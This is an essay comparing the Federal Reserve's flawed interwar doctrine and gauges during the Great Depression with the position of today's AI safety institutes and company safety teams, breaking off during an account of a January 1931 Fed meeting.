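# Safety institutions with a mistaken theory of the danger: the interwar Federal Reserve and AI safety bodies

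## What an operating doctrine is, and the institutions compared here

The Federal Reserve System, or the Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It opened in 1914, and its main purpose was to end banking panics. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them on the same day. In a panic, depositors who fear for their bank rush to take out cash, and their withdrawals can ruin banks that would otherwise have survived. Congress gave the Fed the means to supply banks with extra cash during panics.

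Some 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to David Wheelock's *Monetary Policy in the Great Depression*. The Fed did little to prevent this, apart from a large programme of securities purchases in 1932 that it ended within months. Its officials met and studied credit figures throughout, and most concluded that money was already plentiful. Romer and Romer (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, say this limited response was surely the Fed's most significant error and trace much of it to what the officials believed.

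Governments and companies have set up bodies to guard against dangers from artificial intelligence. These bodies also have to settle on an account of the danger before they can measure it. The Fed's officials seem to have held on to a wrong account, and whether these bodies could do the same depends partly on what kind of failure that was.

### Doctrine, gauge and lock-in

An operating doctrine is the working theory an institution uses to decide what the danger is, what to measure and when to act. It may be unwritten, and the staff may not think of it as a theory. The Fed's doctrine, very roughly, was that money is easy to get when banks borrow little from the Fed and market interest rates are low.

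In AI safety, a threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause which harm, and how. "A novice uses a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon" is a simple threat model. An operating doctrine usually contains one or more threat models, but it also covers which tests to run and the rule for acting on the results.

A gauge is a measurement that an institution uses to judge how safe or dangerous things are. How the institution interprets it depends on its doctrine. A fall in interest rates is a fact, but concluding from it that credit is abundant requires a theory, and someone with a different theory may conclude the opposite.

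Lock-in occurs when an institution keeps its doctrine despite available evidence against it. It does not include cases where officials hold a false theory because nobody at the time could have known better.

A safety institution can also fail when its theory of the danger is sound, and from the outside the two kinds of failure look much alike. An imaginary town at the mouth of a river has a flood office that manages a sea barrier and, upstream, a sluice that can divert river water onto farmland. One spring the snow melts fast, the river rises and the town floods.

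The officers may have a mistaken doctrine. They believe that floods come from the sea, so they check the tide gauge, see that the tide is low and go home. They may lack power, because they know the river is the danger but can't make the landowner who owns the sluice open it. They may lack will, because they control the sluice but leave it shut to avoid ruining the fields of people whose goodwill they need. Or they may have a sound theory but carry it out badly. They understand the river and decide in time to open the sluice, but their crew opens it only half as far as the plan requires.

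Each failure needs a different remedy. A new law would help the officers who lack power, and a better crew would help the ones who bungled the job. Extra power or courage would not help officers with a mistaken doctrine, and could do harm, because at the next flood they might close the sea barrier and trap the river water in the town. Lock-in occurs if they blame the wet streets on blocked drains and keep watching the tide, even though they have on file years of records of the river's height. To tell which failure occurred, an investigator has to find out what the officers were watching and what they told one another before the flood.

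Historians have done this kind of work on the Fed, and they disagree. Wheelock sorts most of their explanations into two groups. In one, officials meant well but did not understand that the situation called for more aggressive action. In the other, they let the money supply contract on purpose, in some versions to serve the interests of commercial banks. Fed officials themselves pleaded a lack of power, at least for the winter of 1931–32, saying that their reserves were too small for large purchases. Romer and Romer combine causes, putting most of the weight on beliefs but adding that the Fed's fractured power structure favoured inaction.

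### Reserves, money and interest rates

A member bank, meaning a commercial bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, keeps a deposit at its regional Federal Reserve Bank. This deposit makes up most of the bank's reserves. The bank uses it to settle payments with other banks and to get banknotes when customers want cash. The law requires a minimum balance.

The Fed supplies reserves in two main ways. A bank can borrow them at the discount window, the Fed's lending facility for banks, at an interest rate called the discount rate. In the Fed's early years, the bank typically handed over short-term business loans it had made and received reserves or banknotes in exchange. The Fed lends this way only when a bank asks. It can also add reserves on its own initiative through an open market purchase, in which it buys securities, usually government debt, and pays by adding the price to the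 reserves of the bank that sold them. Selling securities removes reserves. Reserves also change for reasons outside the Fed's control. Under the gold standard, gold arriving from abroad added to them, and customers withdrawing cash reduced them.

The money stock is the currency held by the public plus bank deposits. M1, the narrow version, includes currency and demand deposits, which a customer can withdraw at any time. M2 adds time deposits, which the customer has agreed to leave for a period. Because deposits make up most of the total, the money stock can shrink a great deal even if the amount of currency stays the same.

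Wheelock explains that the money stock equals the monetary base (currency in circulation plus bank reserves) times a multiplier. The multiplier is (1 + k)/(r + k), where k is the ratio of the public's currency to its deposits and r is the ratio of banks' reserves to those deposits. In an invented example where both ratios are 0.1, the multiplier is 1.1/0.2, or 5.5. If frightened depositors then turn deposits into cash until k is 0.2, the multiplier drops to 1.2/0.3, or 4, and the money stock falls by 27 percent although the base has not changed. If frightened banks also raise r to 0.15, the total fall is about 38 percent. Something similar happened in the first two years of the Depression. Wheelock finds that bank reserves were fairly stable until September 1931 and that the money stock fell because the multiplier did. To hold the money stock steady in such a case, a central bank has to enlarge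 the base quickly.

The nominal interest rate is the rate stated in the loan contract. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus inflation, and it measures what the loan costs in goods. When prices fall, inflation is negative and the real rate is higher than the nominal one, so a loan with a low nominal rate can still be very expensive. For example, a borrower who pays 2 percent in a year when prices drop by 8 percent pays a real rate of 10 percent, since each dollar repaid buys more than each dollar borrowed.

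### The Federal Reserve before 1935

In its first two decades, the Fed was more like a federation than a single institution. *National Monetary Policy by Regional Design* (Wheelock 1997) describes the compromise behind this structure. Congress wanted to limit the power of New York's financiers, but there was little support for a public central bank in Washington. It settled on regional Reserve Banks (twelve in the end) with private owners and a government board to oversee them. The member banks bought the stock of their Reserve Bank and elected six of its nine directors. Each Reserve Bank had a chief executive, called a governor, and proposed its own discount rate, which the Federal Reserve Board in Washington could approve or reject.

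The Board was weak. The Federal Reserve Act did not clearly define its authority, and in official protocol its members ranked with the assistant secretaries of cabinet departments. The Reserve Banks had more power than the Board because they held the System's assets and dealt with its customers. The New York bank was the most powerful, and its governor, Benjamin Strong, led the System in practice until early 1928, when ill health forced him to take leave. He died that October.

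Open market purchases, which later became the Fed's chief instrument, began almost by accident. In late 1921 the Reserve Banks were short of income and started buying government securities for the interest. Officials in New York noticed that the purchases affected market interest rates and credit conditions. The Treasury complained that the purchases made its new debt hard to price. The Reserve Banks responded by forming a committee of five governors, led by Strong, to coordinate their buying. In April 1923 the Board replaced it with an Open Market Investment Committee, which had the same five governors but was under the Board's general supervision. In March 1930, some months into the slump, the committee grew to include all twelve governors, many of whom came with instructions from their own directors. A Reserve Bank could still legally decline to join a purchase that the others had agreed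 on.

Gold limited all of this, because each Reserve Bank had to hold gold worth at least 40 percent of the notes it issued and reserves of 35 percent against its deposits. How far that limit constrained the Fed in the early 1930s and how much its loose structure mattered are both disputed. Wheelock does not regard the structure as the principal cause of the Fed's mistakes. Congress evidently thought the structure mattered. In the Banking Act of 1935, it moved much of the authority to a reconstituted Board of Governors and gave the Federal Open Market Committee, which still sets monetary policy, its present form.

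### The size of the collapse

Wheelock's earlier article gives figures for the downturn. From 1929 to 1933 the money stock fell by one-third and the price level by 25 percent. Gross national product fell by 48 percent in current dollars and by 33 percent after adjusting for falling prices. Unemployment rose from under 4 percent to 25 percent. Real output did not return to its 1929 level until 1937, and unemployment stayed above 10 percent until the Second World War. The banks that failed held $6.8 billion in deposits, and the country had no deposit insurance. Depositors lost somewhat less than that, because some of the banks reopened and some depositors got their money back.

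Other sources give different figures because they use different statistical series. Romer and Romer put the fall in money at 26 percent, in prices at 25 percent and in output at 27 percent. Wheelock's own later paper puts the fall in prices at one-third. Even the unemployment rate for 1929, before most of the downturn, is 3.2 percent in the standard series and 4.6 percent in a revised one. The fall in money was very large in any of these series, and it happened while most Federal Reserve officials thought that money was easy.

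### AI safety institutes and company safety teams

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded one in November 2023, now named the AI Security Institute, and ten other countries have similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The British institute is not a regulator. It depends on voluntary cooperation, and British law gives it no right to see a model before release, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days. The institute's influence comes from its advice. In November it wrote to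 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and he cited the letter before a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The National Security Agency has a larger role than the center in assessing models' hacking ability. The agency's director decides, by a classified standard, which models the government will ask to see for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners, and companies take part voluntarily.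 The director also sets that standard, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The companies that build the most capable models also have their own safety teams, which test models and work on safeguards. These teams work under a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it does when they appear. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, quotes two companies applying such rules. OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold. Anthropic thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards of "AI Safety Level 3", a level on the company's own scale that no model had yet reached. Each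 company had both set the threshold and judged how close its models were to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. A safety team can hold up a release only as far as its company's management allows. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

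## The theory the Federal Reserve worked by

Most of the Fed's operating doctrine was older than the Fed. Its core was the real bills doctrine, the theory that there cannot be too much or too little money if banks lend only against real bills. A real bill is a business's promise to pay within a few months, given to finance producing or moving goods.

Suppose a shoemaker needs $10,000 worth of leather. He signs a promise to pay in ninety days and takes it to his bank, which adds $10,000 to his account. That deposit is new money. He pays the tanner, makes the shoes and sells them. When he repays the bank, the money ceases to exist. Bankers called this kind of loan self-liquidating, because selling the goods it financed raised the cash to pay it off. A loan to someone holding a warehouse of wheat until the price rises finances no new goods. Bankers believed the money from that loan stayed in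 circulation and pushed up prices.

### From the needs of trade to M = PQ

Fed officials never wrote this reasoning down as equations. Humphrey (2000), in *Monetary Policy Frameworks and Indicators for the Federal Reserve in the 1920s*, did it for them, working from their speeches, writings and testimony. He begins with the needs of trade, N, which he defines as the value of goods in process, G. Businesses draw up bills, B, equal in value to those goods, and offer them as collateral for the loans they ask for, L(d). Banks grant every request that comes with a real bill, so the loans they supply, L(s), equal the loans their customers demand. They pay out the loans as new deposits or banknotes, which make up the money stock, M. The whole chain is

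N = G = B = L(d) = L(s) = M

When the goods reach the market, their value is their price, P, times their quantity, Q. Humphrey assumes that the stock of goods in process turns over once per period, so G = PQ and therefore

M = PQ

There is always just enough money to buy what the economy has produced, at existing prices.

Some of these steps are weaker than they look. Economists usually write the relation between money and spending as MV = PQ, where V is velocity, the number of times an average dollar changes hands in a given period. The real bills version sets V at one, as if people spent each dollar once on finished goods and the bank then cancelled it. Critics at the time pointed out that the tanner and others may spend the shoemaker's dollars several times before the shoemaker repays his loan, and that his bank may then lend the money again.

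The worse fault, and the one Humphrey stresses, is that the theory takes P and Q as given, determined by technology, harvests and speculation, when money also affects both. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units at $1 each, the needs of trade and the money stock are both $100. If demand weakens and output falls to 95 units at 95 cents, the needs of trade fall to about $90. Businesses bring fewer bills to the banks, old loans are repaid, and the money stock shrinks to about $90 too. People with less money spend less, so output and prices fall again, perhaps to 90 units at 90 cents, and the needs of trade drop to $81. M equals PQ at every stage, so an official who compares money with the needs of trade will find nothing wrong, however far the fall goes. Creating money to stop the fall would break his own rule, because trade no longer "needs" the extra dollars.

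The reverse happens in a boom. Higher prices raise the value of goods in process, which justifies larger bills, more loans and more money, and prices rise again. The equation does not determine the level at which either process stops.

In the nineteenth century the gold standard limited the harm the real-bills doctrine could do. Glasner (2023), in *Central Banking and the Real-Bills Doctrine*, traces the doctrine to Adam Smith, who offered it as a rule of thumb for a single bank. A bank that had to redeem its notes in gold or silver on demand was safer if its loans came due quickly. Smith did not mean it as a way for a central bank to keep prices stable, but after the Bank of England stopped redeeming its notes in 1797 and prices rose, its directors defended themselves by saying they had lent only on real bills, and the confusion persisted. Under a working gold standard, a central bank had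 little control over the price level. In Glasner's account, the Fed had a great deal of control because by 1920 the United States held more than half of the world's monetary gold.

The doctrine still has defenders. One of them, Mike Sproul, argued in a reply to Glasner that new money causes no inflation if the issuing bank acquires assets of equal value, and that the doctrine would therefore favour creating money in a shortage. Glasner answered that the doctrine is very restrictive about which assets count. For the Fed, this restriction was the important part, because in a slump there are still plenty of government bonds to buy but few new bills from trade.

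### The Federal Reserve Act

Congress wrote much of the doctrine into law. The long title of the *Federal Reserve Act* (1913) lists among the Act's purposes "to furnish an elastic currency" and "to afford means of rediscounting commercial paper". An elastic currency expands and contracts with trade. Rediscounting is discount-window lending against bills that banks have accepted from their customers.

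The detailed provisions reflect the same theory. In Section 13, the U.S. Congress (1913) let the Reserve Banks rediscount only paper "arising out of actual commercial transactions". The paper had to fall due within ninety days, or six months if it came from farming. Loans for trading in stocks and bonds did not qualify, except for trading in US government securities. Section 14 required the Reserve Banks to set their discount rates "with a view of accommodating commerce and business". Section 16 tied paper money to trade loans too, by requiring a Reserve Bank that wanted new Federal Reserve notes to put up rediscounted bills of equal value. Congress set no goal of stabilising prices or output.

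This design put the Fed at the end of the causal chain. Trade determined how much banks lent and how much money they created. Banks then had to hold a fraction of that money in reserves, which they could borrow from the Fed by rediscounting the bills they had just accepted. If the required fraction was a tenth, a bank that created $1 million of new deposits would borrow $100,000 at the discount window.

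According to Timberlake, in *Gold Standards and the Real Bills Doctrine in U.S. Monetary Policy*, the law's drafters expected the gold standard to go on determining the money stock, with real bills taking care of only seasonal and cyclical variations. Within a year Europe was at war, and the gold standard stopped working as planned. Section 14 of the law also gave the Federal Reserve the power to buy and sell government bonds, which had no obvious place in the real bills doctrine.

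### The Tenth Annual Report

Central banks had traditionally watched their reserve ratio, the ratio of their gold to their notes and deposits, and raised interest rates when it fell. After the war, most countries were off the gold standard and their gold was flowing to America, so the Fed could learn little about American business from the ratio. In its Tenth Annual Report, which covers 1923, the Federal Reserve Board (1924) proposed replacing the ratio with two tests of whether the Fed was supplying the right credit.

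Under the qualitative test, credit had to be for a productive use, which meant agriculture, industry or trade. Investment and speculation did not qualify, nor did a merchant's holding goods off the market in the hope of a higher price. Under the quantitative test, the amount of credit had to match a "commensurate increase in the Nation's aggregate productivity". To apply this second test, the Board and the Reserve Banks made a serious statistical effort for the time. They gathered monthly figures on production, employment, stocks of goods and trade, and turned them into index numbers to compare with the growth of credit.

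The Board then wrote that there would be "little danger" of too much credit as long as the credit went to productive uses, so an official who was satisfied about the purpose hardly needed to check the amount. Humphrey finds that the Fed largely abandoned quantitative tests after 1924.

The purpose of a loan was also hard to establish. The Board admitted that a bank might bring in a farmer's note when it was short of funds because it had lent to speculators. Benjamin Strong of the New York Reserve Bank objected on the same grounds, that credit is fluid and the type of paper doesn't show where the money goes. Many officials still treated the paper as evidence of the use throughout the 1920s. In the pure doctrine, all production was a proper use of credit, including production of goods to be stored. The ban on credit for hoarding goods was an amendment, made after officials had watched businesses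 pile up stocks in the boom of 1919–20 and dump them in the slump that followed.

The Board was less passive in this report than Humphrey's algebra suggests. It wrote that good policy in bad times would discourage "enforced liquidation", the hurried calling-in of old loans, and that industry should have "cheaper credit" when recovering from a setback. But the cheaper credit was for a recovery already in progress. In a recession, the Board wrote, the Fed "takes up the slack", apparently meaning that it absorbs credit that businesses have stopped using.

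### The scissors effect

Open market purchases should have been a serious problem for the doctrine. When the Fed bought government securities, it acquired paper that financed no trade, and it acted on its own initiative instead of waiting for a bank to ask. The purchases should also have been unnecessary, since banks could get all the reserves they needed at the discount window.

In 1922 and 1923, officials noticed that when the Fed sold securities, banks lost reserves and borrowed nearly the same amount back at the discount window. When it bought securities, banks used the proceeds to repay their loans. This observation let officials keep both the purchases and the doctrine. An economist later named the pattern the scissors effect, because the Fed's securities holdings and the banks' borrowing moved in opposite directions. In Humphrey's notation, the change in borrowed reserves equals minus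 the change in the Fed's securities, so total reserves don't change.

The Federal Reserve Board reported that the borrowing of 1923 had been "substantially equal" to the fall in its open market holdings. Its own tables support this only roughly. Between the daily averages of 1922 and 1923, the Fed's holdings of government securities and acceptances (bills that a bank has guaranteed) fell by $202 million and borrowing rose by $165 million, about four-fifths as much. Between the year-end balance sheets, holdings fell by $220 million and borrowing rose by only $105 million. Incoming gold was also supplying reserves in 1923, so there was no reason to expect an exact match. Borrowing did generally tend to offset changes in the holdings, though the Board conceded that individual Reserve Banks outside the big financial centres often saw no such offset.

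After the Fed took reserves away, the banks borrowed them back. The Board treated this as a test of demand and concluded that the existing volume of credit "was not in excess of the demand". Banks usually had to present real bills to borrow, so the volume of credit seemed to match the needs of trade.

Banks' behaviour in 1923 was weak evidence for the real bills doctrine, because believers in almost any other theory could have predicted it too. A bank that loses required reserves must replace them quickly or cut its lending, and borrowing is usually faster. It would borrow whether its deposits came from loans to shoemakers or to share speculators, and whether the country had the right amount of money or twice that.

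### The Riefler-Burgess doctrine

Some officials drew the bolder conclusion that if banks borrow when the Fed sells securities and repay when it buys them, the Fed can make them borrow or repay as it chooses. Two Fed economists, Winfield Riefler and W. Randolph Burgess, developed this into a theory of how policy works, which later economists named after them. Strong firmly supported the theory.

The Riefler-Burgess doctrine rests on the claim that banks dislike being in debt to the Fed, even when they could lend the borrowed money at a profit. Suppose the Fed sells $100 million of securities and banks borrow $100 million to replace the lost reserves. Total reserves have not changed, but the banks now have a debt they are anxious to repay. They call in loans and make fewer new ones, and market interest rates rise. When the Fed buys securities, banks repay their debts and lend more freely,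 and rates fall. The Fed therefore came to use bank borrowing and interest rates as its two main gauges, taking high levels as a sign of tight money and low levels as a sign of easy money.

In 1926 Strong gave figures for the rule. He considered the system under pressure when all member banks together owed the Fed $500 million to $600 million, or when New York City banks owed about $100 million. He considered the situation comfortable when the New York banks owed $50 million or less. For comparison, member banks had owed $723 million at the end of 1923.

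This gauge can mislead because banks can get out of debt in more than one way. Suppose the New York banks owe the Fed $100 million and must hold reserves of 10 percent against deposits. If the Fed buys $60 million of securities, the banks can use the money to repay $60 million. They can also repay that much if the Fed does nothing but business is so bad that customers pay off old loans and take out no new ones. Deposits then shrink by $600 million, so the banks need $60 million less in reserves and use it to repay the Fed. Either way they now owe $40 million, which is comfortable by Strong's standard. The gauge gives the same reading whether the Fed has eased policy or the money stock has shrunk by $600 million.

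Interest rates have the same defect, because they fall both when lenders have more to lend and when fewer people want to borrow. The Riefler-Burgess gauges were probably useful over short periods when demand for credit was steady and the Fed's own purchases and sales caused most of the movement. They were least reliable in a deep slump, as the years after 1929 showed.

### Liquidationism

The real bills doctrine gave officials a reason to let money shrink in a depression, but it did not fully explain what caused depressions. Many officials explained them with liquidationism, the view that a depression is the necessary correction of an earlier speculative boom. Wheelock quotes the British economist Lionel Robbins, who argued that businesses in a boom take on debts they cannot repay and pile up goods they cannot sell at a profit. Recovery cannot begin until these bad commitments are liquidated,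 meaning sold off or written off. On this view, cheap money during a slump delays the liquidation and may start new speculation.

Anderson (1965), in *A Half-Century of Federal Reserve Policymaking, 1914-1964*, found this theory throughout the minutes of the Fed's meetings during the depression of 1920–21. Officials generally held that the slump was the inevitable aftermath of war and inflation. "Nature brought it on," one Reserve Bank chief remarked. Respected people shared this view, including Professor Sprague of Harvard, who thought that easier credit in 1920 would have delayed the slump and made it worse. In the spring of 1921, with prices still falling, a large majority of officials opposed lower discount rates. They argued that liquidation was not finished and that cheaper credit would go into speculation.

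Critics accused the Fed of forcing that deflation, but the minutes support the officials. They wanted "orderly liquidation", neither too slow nor too fast. At a meeting in April 1921, nobody spoke in favour of pressing banks to call in their loans, and the head of one Reserve Bank said that spring that it would be "little short of a crime" to force the sale of commodities. Anderson worked for the Philadelphia Reserve Bank and may have read the records sympathetically, but he had access to them before outside scholars did.

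Not every official remained a liquidationist. By the mid-1920s, Anderson reports, some thought the Fed should make money easy in a depression, just as it should restrain a boom. In the mild recession of 1927, the Fed bought securities on a large scale and cut its discount rate. Adolph Miller, a member of the Board, told a Senate committee in 1931 that this policy was one of the most costly errors by any banking system in 75 years. He argued that business at the time "could not use and was not asking for increased money", so the new reserves had fed the stock market boom and led to the crash.

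Miller's complaint combines the two theories. If trade determines how much money the country needs, any extra must go into speculation. And if speculation causes depressions, then a central bank that creates extra money in a slump helps cause the next one. George Norris, the governor of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, reasoned similarly in June 1930, when he blamed the slump on overproduction and warned that easier money might cause more of it.

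### The quantity theory and its gauges

Economists had been testing a different theory, the quantity theory of money, against data since before the Fed opened. It holds that changes in the money stock cause changes in the price level and, for a time, in output. Irving Fisher, its best-known American advocate, started from the equation of exchange, MV = PT, where T is the volume of trade and the other letters mean the same as before. The equation is true by definition, since what buyers spend always equals what sellers receive, so Fisher had to add claims about causes to turn it into a theory. He argued that velocity and trade do not adjust to cancel out a change in money, so prices have to change.

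In Fisher's account of the business cycle, as Humphrey reconstructs it, prices fall when the money stock falls. Lenders are slow to notice and leave their nominal rates too high, so the real rate rises. Wages, rents and raw material costs also lag behind prices, which squeezes profits. Firms then invest less, produce less and lay off workers. On this account, a central bank could prevent much of the cycle by keeping the price level stable, and Fisher thought the Fed had the means to do so.

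The early evidence was mixed. When the economist Warren Persons checked a colleague's figures for 1878 to 1901, he found a correlation of only 0.23 between actual prices and those the equation predicted. Fisher got 0.97 for 1896 to 1909. Sceptics could reply that a close fit proved little, since an equation that is true by definition will always fit if the measurements are good. Fisher's later work was less open to this objection. In 1925 he found a correlation of 0.94 between past price changes and the volume of trade, and the following year he found 0.90 for employment. He also relied on the statistician Holbrook Working's estimate that changes in money preceded changes in prices by about eight months. This timing supports Fisher's theory, but it does not rule out the Board's view, in the Tenth Annual Report, that credit and prices both respond to common causes in business.

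The two theories gave officials different things to watch, and different conclusions to draw in a slump:

| What officials observe | Conclusion under the Fed's doctrine | Conclusion under Fisher's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Banks borrow little from the Fed | Money is easy | None until the money stock is known |
| Nominal interest rates are low | Money is easy | Money may be tight if prices are falling |
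| The money stock is falling | Trade needs less money | Money is tight |
| The price level is falling | Past speculation is working itself out | Money is tight |

Fed economists knew Fisher's gauges and rejected them, arguing against them most fully at congressional hearings on price stability between 1926 and 1928. Some of their objections were practical. Walter Stewart called a price index a meaningless average of prices that move in different directions. Miller said prices respond too late to be useful, and Charles Hamlin, another Board member, asked what the Fed should do if one index rose while another fell. These objections were fair in ordinary times, but they matter much less when every index is falling.

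Their more basic objection was that the Fed could not control the money stock, because the public determined it by deciding how much to borrow. The scissors effect seemed to support this, since banks used whatever reserves the Fed added to repay their loans from it. But once the banks had repaid all their discount window debt, further purchases by the Fed would leave them with extra reserves, though they might let those reserves sit idle.

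## How the Fed's gauges read safe while money collapsed

Between July 1929 and July 1930, the large commercial banks of New York City cut their debt to the Fed from $319 million to zero. Borrowing by member banks across the country fell from $1,096 million to $226 million over the same period, and short-term interest rates dropped sharply. By the thresholds Benjamin Strong had described in 1926, money was extremely easy, yet the money stock was already shrinking.

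### Two sets of readings

Humphrey compares the Fed's gauges with those that Irving Fisher and other quantity theorists recommended. In the first two years of the slump they pointed in opposite directions:

| Gauge | Used by | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Member banks' borrowing from the Fed | The Fed | One-fifth of its October 1929 level by mid-1931 |
| Market interest rates | The Fed | One-third of their October 1929 level by mid-1931 |
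| M1 | Quantity theorists | Down 3.7 percent in 1930 and 6.3 percent in 1931 |
| Price level | Quantity theorists | Down by more than a tenth from 1929 to 1931 |
| Short-term real interest rate | Quantity theorists | 10.5 percent in mid-1931, over six points above 1929 |

Officials relied on the first two rows and concluded that the Fed had already done what it could. The other three rows showed that money was tight and getting tighter. The two falls in M1 add up to almost 10 percent.

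The M1 figures come from the economist Lauchlin Currie, who submitted a Harvard thesis on the subject in January 1931 and published a book in 1934. Officials in 1931 therefore could not have looked up that year's fall in his work, but they could have calculated it from data the Fed regularly collected from banks.

Officials could also have learned more by looking at a wider range of interest rates. Wheelock shows that long-term rates fell much less than short-term ones, and that yields on risky corporate bonds rose during the first three years of the Depression. Companies with doubtful credit were paying more to borrow, even before adjusting for falling prices.

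Some of the evidence for tight money is weaker than the table suggests. Wheelock, who also finds real rates above 10 percent, calculates them from inflation over the following year, which nobody knew at the time. Borrowers who expected prices to stop falling would have thought their loans much cheaper than they turned out to be. And for part of the Depression, prices fell faster than the money stock, so the money people still had could buy more than before. In 1976 the economist Peter Temin cited this and the low short-term rates to argue that there was no monetary squeeze before September 1931. Another economist, James Hamilton, replied that the purchasing power of money had grown too slowly to prevent one. So a careful economist could still find the Fed's gauges persuasive more than forty years later, although by then the fall in the money stock was well documented.

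### The Fed's response in three recessions

The Fed bought large amounts of securities in the recessions of 1924 and 1927. Wheelock compares those purchases with the ones it made after the crash of October 1929, using quarterly figures for industrial production, the Fed's holdings of government securities, member-bank borrowing and the New York Reserve Bank's discount rate. The changes below are calculated from his figures, with dollar amounts in millions.

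| Period | Industrial production | Member-bank borrowing | Rise in Fed's securities holdings | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1923 to July 1924 | Down 15% | 873 to 315 | 376 | 4.5% to 3.5% |
| January to October 1927 | Down 5% | 481 to 424 | 196 | 4.0% to 3.5% |
| October 1929 to January 1930 | Down 10% | 885 to 501 | 331 | 6.0% to 4.5% |
| January 1930 to July 1931 | Down 23% | 501 to 169 | 189 | 4.5% to 1.5% |

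For each percentage point that production fell, the Fed added about $25 million of securities in 1923–24, $42 million in 1927 and $33 million in the three months after the crash. From January 1930 it added about $8 million. These ratios depend on the dates chosen, but the last ratio is too much lower than the others for the choice of dates to explain the difference.

The Fed's first reaction to the crash was about as strong as its reactions in the 1920s. Banks owed it $885 million at the time, close to the figure of autumn 1923. By April 1930 they owed $231 million, and the Fed's purchases had nearly stopped. From January 1930 to August 1931, borrowing averaged $241 million nationally and only $8 million among New York City banks. Wheelock concludes that officials were probably following the same guide throughout, and that following it led them to buy a great deal in the 1920s and very little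 in 1930 and 1931.

I would not expect one gauge to explain every purchase, and it doesn't.

In July 1924 the New York City banks owed the Fed only $13 million, well within the range Strong considered comfortable, yet the Fed bought another $118 million of securities by October. In 1924 and 1927 it also wanted low American interest rates to help Britain by encouraging gold to flow to London. Wheelock finds that both domestic and foreign aims mattered in those years.

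A low discount rate adds reserves only if banks borrow from the Fed, and the New York banks had stopped borrowing. The cut of three percentage points in 1930 and 1931, shown in the last column of the table, therefore doesn't mean that the Fed did more in those years than ever before.

### How the borrowing rule fails in a severe slump

A central bank that guides its policy by how much banks borrow from it may do less as a slump gets worse. Suppose member banks owe the Fed $900 million, and the Fed buys securities only while that debt exceeds $500 million. Each dollar the Fed spends on securities lets the banks repay a dollar.

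In a mild slump, customers want slightly fewer loans. Deposits shrink, the banks need fewer reserves, and they repay $100 million. They still owe $800 million, so the Fed buys $300 million of securities and brings their debt down to $500 million. With less debt to worry about, the banks lend more willingly.

In a severe slump, demand for loans falls so far that banks repay $600 million without any help. They then owe $300 million, which is below the Fed's threshold, so under the rule the Fed buys nothing, even though the economy needs more help than in the mild slump. With a 10 percent reserve requirement, deposits shrink by about $6 billion, compared with $1 billion in the mild slump.

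Falling loan demand was only one reason banks could repay the Fed in 1930. Gold was also arriving from abroad, and the public was returning currency to the banks. By Wheelock's figures, these two flows on their own would have added more than $350 million to bank reserves that year, but the Fed's loans and other assets shrank by almost as much, so reserves barely grew. Officials could see the low borrowing and think money was plentiful, although much of the new gold had only replaced credit from the Fed.

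### The refused purchases of 1930

George Harrison, who had succeeded Strong as governor of the New York Reserve Bank, wanted to buy more securities in the summer of 1930. Most of the other Reserve Banks opposed him, and the Fed did little.

Romer and Romer have collected the opponents' arguments. One official wrote that with "credit cheap and redundant", making it cheaper would not speed recovery. Another objected to lowering "abnormally low interest rates" any further. One warned that "cheap money is a stimulant" but that a large enough dose would bring on a headache. Some thought the Fed should save its reserves until businesses wanted them, and others feared new speculation.

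George Norris of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank made the fullest case at a meeting in September. He called the slump the inevitable result of an "economic debauch" and denied that cheap money could cure it. He recommended lower production, smaller inventories, less debt and more saving. He also complained that the Fed had been supplying credit "when it was not wanted and could not be used". The officials decided to keep conditions as they were, a policy recorded in the Board's minutes of 1 October as maintaining the "status quo" (Federal Reserve, 1930).

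New York disagreed with the others only to a limited extent. The historian Elmus Wicker, whom Wheelock cites, finds that Harrison stopped pressing for purchases once the New York banks were no longer borrowing.

### "Too cheap" after the first panic

A few weeks later, the Fed could no longer keep conditions as they were. In the last quarter of 1930, a wave of bank failures frightened depositors into holding more cash and banks into holding more reserves. Both reactions reduced the money multiplier, and with it the money stock.

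The New York Reserve Bank did respond to the emergency by buying securities from two member banks in difficulty and, on 24 December, cutting its discount rate to 2 percent. Harrison later explained that the cut was partly meant to show the public that money was freely available without issuing a reassuring statement, which might look foolish after the next small bank failed.

The governors met in Washington on 21 January 1931. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of Meeting of the Open Market Policy Conference* (1931) show how they interpreted the weeks after the panic. Banks in New York had more reserves than the law required and were lending reserves to one another overnight at a quarter of one percent. James McDougal of Chicago thought money was "too cheap". John Calkins of San Francisco proposed selling government securities to correct any "over-sloppy condition in the money market", and several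 others agreed.

Adolph Miller of the Board asked what the surplus reserves meant. Harrison answered that borrowers wanted few loans and that banks were reluctant to use their funds. Miller suggested that banks might be too cautious and too eager to hold cash. This was close to a correct diagnosis, because a frightened bank keeps extra reserves when it expects a run and does not regard them as surplus. Harrison agreed that caution was one reason easy money had not worked better. Neither man concluded that the Fed should supply more reserves until the banks felt safe.

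Officials at the meeting also heard evidence that the surplus was local to New York. Miller asked whether banks elsewhere had extra reserves, and the governors of the Boston and Chicago Reserve Banks answered that banks in their districts did not.

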